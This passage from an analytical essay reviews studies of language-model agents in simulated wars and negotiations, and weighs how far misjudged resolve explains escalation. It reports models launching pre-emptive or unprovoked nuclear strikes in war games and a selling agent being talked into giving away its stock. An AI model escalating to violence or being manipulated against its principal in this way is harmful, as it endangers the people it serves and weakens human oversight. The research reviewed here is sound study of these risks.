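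The objection to this premise is that many negotiators get plenty of practice. A company that runs thousands of supplier negotiations could reach 72 threats quickly and correct the bias before the next batch, but a government in a nuclear crisis can't. Errors are therefore hardest to correct in rare crises, where they could do the most harm.

### Striking first out of fear

An agent can also escalate by overestimating hostility. Suppose a neighbour moves troops to the border. Waiting costs the agent nothing if this is only an exercise and 10 points if the neighbour is about to attack. Striking first costs 4 points either way. If h is the probability that an attack is coming, striking first is better when

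10h > 4,

or when h is above 0.4.

If 20 in 100 such neighbours are about to attack, an agent that waits loses 2 points on average, so it should wait. An agent that thinks 50 in 100 are about to attack expects to lose 5 points by waiting, so it strikes every time and starts 80 wars against neighbours that weren't going to attack.

The historical evidence doesn't show which path is more common. In *What Is Escalation?* (2024), Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues used records of each side's actions in 475 international crises to estimate which kinds tended to shorten or lengthen a crisis. They found support for neither of Jervis's two models in its classic form. They also note that the same move, such as mobilising troops on a border, has preceded calm in one crisis and instability in another.

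### Two war games from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight copies of a model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries exchanged messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

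Even in the neutral scenario, which began without an invasion or a cyberattack, GPT-3.5's average daily escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 chose no violent actions in that scenario. GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose nuclear options for 7.1% of its actions. Every model tended to build up its military, and scores sometimes jumped by more than 50% in a single turn.

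The label "neutral" described only the opening events. The instructions gave some countries the aim of changing the world order and others the aim of preserving it, so their goals conflicted from the start. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals. They also didn't measure how firm or hostile each country thought the others were, so their results can't distinguish misjudgment from the competent pursuit of hostile goals.

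The agents' written reasoning includes examples of both fear and indifference. GPT-3.5, playing the country Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple to remove the threat of Purple's new nuclear weapons. This attack resembles the pre-emptive path. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it," which contain no judgment of an opponent.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did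 so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

The briefing listed three presidential priorities in order: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues added this list to the models' instructions, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose less often to hold fire unless fired upon. The models made more aggressive choices even though the list included avoiding escalation, perhaps because that priority ranked last. The opponent was the same with and without the list, so a changed view of China is unlikely to explain the difference.

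People and models both changed their responses depending on whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo. But China's behaviour was scripted, and the teams' choices in the first move had no effect on the second, so a misjudged move could not provoke a reaction, though the game could still reveal aggressive preferences. The models also failed to imitate differences between people, since describing every player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to their choices.

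### Wars that began before any evidence

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, by the Oxford political scientist Maxim Chupilkin, uses newer models and a much simpler game. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. An agent does best if it alone attacks, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if only the other attacks. The game ends after any attack or after ten periods, a limit the agents don't know about.

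One variant adds a third agent, another tells the agents that there are exactly ten periods, and the last lets them post public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of every version.

| Version | Wars in 80 games | Wars in the first period | Wars with only one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 | 51 | 25 |
| Three agents | 65 | 59 | 14 |
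| Known length | 80 | 60 | 28 |
| Public messages | 34 | 33 | 27 |

In the original version, all but one of the wars began before either agent had seen the other do anything, so the attackers in those wars had no threat or past behaviour to misread. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is true whatever the opponent is like.

The rules explain much of this. In any single period, attacking gives a better result than doing nothing, whatever the other agent does. An agent's only reason to hold back is the prospect of further peaceful periods. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without assigning them points, so nobody can calculate what those periods are worth or show that an attack was a mistake.

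When the agents know the game lasts ten periods, the textbook strategy is to attack immediately. Both sides should attack in the tenth period, so neither has anything to protect by holding back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. All 80 of these games ended in war, including 20 played by Sonnet, which never went to war in the original version. The deadline caused these wars, which did not require either side to misjudge the other.

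Fear may still have played a part in the original version. In 25 of its 52 wars, only one side attacked, so the other side was peaceful in that period. If the attacker feared an imminent attack, it was wrong, but it may instead have wanted to exploit a peaceful opponent.

The agents' written reasoning doesn't settle this. Chupilkin classified 27.9% of the entries in the original version as precautionary or pre-emptive and 50.8% as attempts to cooperate in a game of unknown length. But a peaceful game produced 20 entries, while a game with war in the first period produced only two, so about 84% of the entries came from games that stayed peaceful. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of why the wars began.

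Public messages reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%. First-period wars fell from 51 to 33, even though agents could not read each other's messages until the following period, so this early drop can't be explained by messages correcting misjudgments. Merely having the channel seems to have made agents more willing to try peace. Some then used it to prevent surprises. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", although the rules did not enforce such promises.

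### Students escalated too

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with students at American universities. The students took part in four simulations, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from short menus in every round. The models received the same briefings and menus.

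Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. ChatGPT's choices changed comparatively little, while Gemini's and Claude's became much more severe. Because the students escalated too, the way the scenarios developed is a more natural explanation for the increase than a flaw specific to language models.

Part of the rise may also come from the mix of scenarios. The wildfire, which had no foreign adversary, lasted only one round, so the second round contained only international disputes. Models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. The wildfire's absence may explain some of this fall too, because agreement had been highest in that scenario.

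The models' explanations give little evidence that misjudged resolve caused the escalation. They focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little reasoning about adversaries. The models may have chosen harsher actions without closely considering how the other side would react. Solopova and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict those reactions, so the results can't show whether a prediction was wrong. Of these simulations, only Payne's recorded explicit forecasts, but the victory rules, deadlines and scenario wording could also explain the escalation there.

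### Can a strong reasoner stand in for a person?

Researchers also use model agents to explore how people might behave in a dispute. Models that reason better might be less suitable for this, because people hesitate, misread their own leverage and concede late, while companies train models to find correct answers consistently. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) cites two studies in which post-training made models' responses less like people's, and another that found the opposite.

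In Andric's own experiment, five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns. On each turn, one agent could support, oppose, concede, counter or leave, and an authority would decide whatever they failed to settle. Without structured notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement. None of the 135 runs with the models' reasoning modes switched on reached a deal.

Reasoning made some of the failures look more human. In a scenario about electricity shortages, all 15 DeepSeek V3.2 runs failed, although the model softened its position in 93% of them and no two followed the same path. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn.

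This doesn't show that reasoning makes models worse at imitating people. Without reasoning, the agents had reached agreement in only one of 180 runs, so the rate could hardly have fallen further. Andric concludes only that a model's skill at solving problems doesn't indicate how realistically it behaves, and that researchers have to test realism separately.

Missing information about the other parties doesn't seem to cause the deadlock. Agents stayed deadlocked when the researcher gave them a ready-made record of who had softened their position. When they wrote their own notes on concessions, open issues and their opponents, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement.

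Holding out might also have been sensible, since the authority would settle everything and the instructions assigned no value to agreement. Andric replies that a simple scripted negotiator, which conceded as time ran out, reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. This shows that agreement was possible, but not that it was worth the concessions. Whether or not holding out was sensible, a forecaster who ran this simulation could predict deadlock or compromise depending on whether the agents kept notes.

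### Which agents negotiate, and with whose approval

Firms have gone furthest in using agents for real negotiations. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to make deals with suppliers on a large scale, but it doesn't describe when a person has to approve a deal.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* shows more clearly what an agent may do by itself. Volunteers told the company's model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their agents then posted listings, haggled, closed deals and confirmed the trades in a workplace chat program, and an in-person step followed. People therefore controlled their agents mainly through their initial instructions rather than by approving each offer.

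In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after a chat of about five minutes with each one. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. This source of error is separate from misreading the other side, because an agent that doesn't know how much its client wants something can't tell when to stand firm, however well it judges its counterpart.

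Consumers have made little use of agents so far. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, 2,000 times as much. Many of the agents' orders probably involved no bargaining.

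No agent is publicly known to have negotiated on behalf of a government. The closest documented use is giving advice. Rivera and colleagues cite a July 2023 news report that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for military planning in a simulated conflict.

### Failed deals, giveaways and retaliation

Walking away is the mildest form of escalation in commerce, and agents in simulations rarely do it. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 models run a simulated business. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, and the agent refused in 72 of those. The agents also bought little from the toughest suppliers, which made up 11% of the honest ones but received 4.8% of the money. About 99% of the supply-chain negotiations in Liang and Xu ended in agreement.

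Failure is much more common against a stubborn counterpart. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 bought from a stubborn seller in only 6.64% of cases. A smaller model trained to bargain did so in 40.04%, and its average score was positive, so at least some of GPT-5.4's failures were avoidable. GPT-5.4 may have underestimated the seller's firmness, or judged it correctly but failed to find an acceptable offer.

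A good bargaining strategy can lead to some failed deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models with 216 people and with programs that applied Bayes' rule. The programs gained the most from trading, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models made more conservative proposals.

Aggression can prevent agreement in negotiations between language models too. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran over 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from participants in an international competition. MIT Sloan reports that aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but more often reached an impasse.

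More evidence of this kind may be coming. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), a news item from 5 December, describes a comparison of five leading models as bargainers. It doesn't identify the models, the winner or the underlying paper, so it can't yet support any claim about how well agents judge resolve.

In the clearest documented failure of a real selling agent, the agent gave in instead of escalating. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* talked an agent there into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

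Simulated buyers can also give in too easily. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent agreed to pay $900. A spending limit enforced by the payment software would have blocked that purchase, whatever the agent believed about the seller.

There is no well-documented case of a deployed agent provoking retaliation by misjudging a threat, but it could happen. For example, a supplier might say it will stop deliveries unless a retailer pays more. If the retailer's agent takes this for a bluff and cancels an order, the supplier might stop deliveries and sue. A firm could interrupt this kind of escalation by requiring a person to approve any step that is hard to reverse, such as cancelling a contract.

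A second model could also check the first. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* suggests combining models with different tendencies, much as a diplomatic team benefits from different kinds of people. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If both underestimate the supplier's resolve, the second opinion will make the firm more confident in a bad decision.

For governments, the more immediate concern is advice that makes a leader less willing to concede. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to carry out an agent's recommendations with minimal deliberation, which would leave the agent effectively in charge. With the stakes in the first row of the table, a 12-point error by an adviser would be enough to make a leader press on instead of conceding. Requiring the leader's approval won't prevent this unless the leader has some other way to judge the threat.
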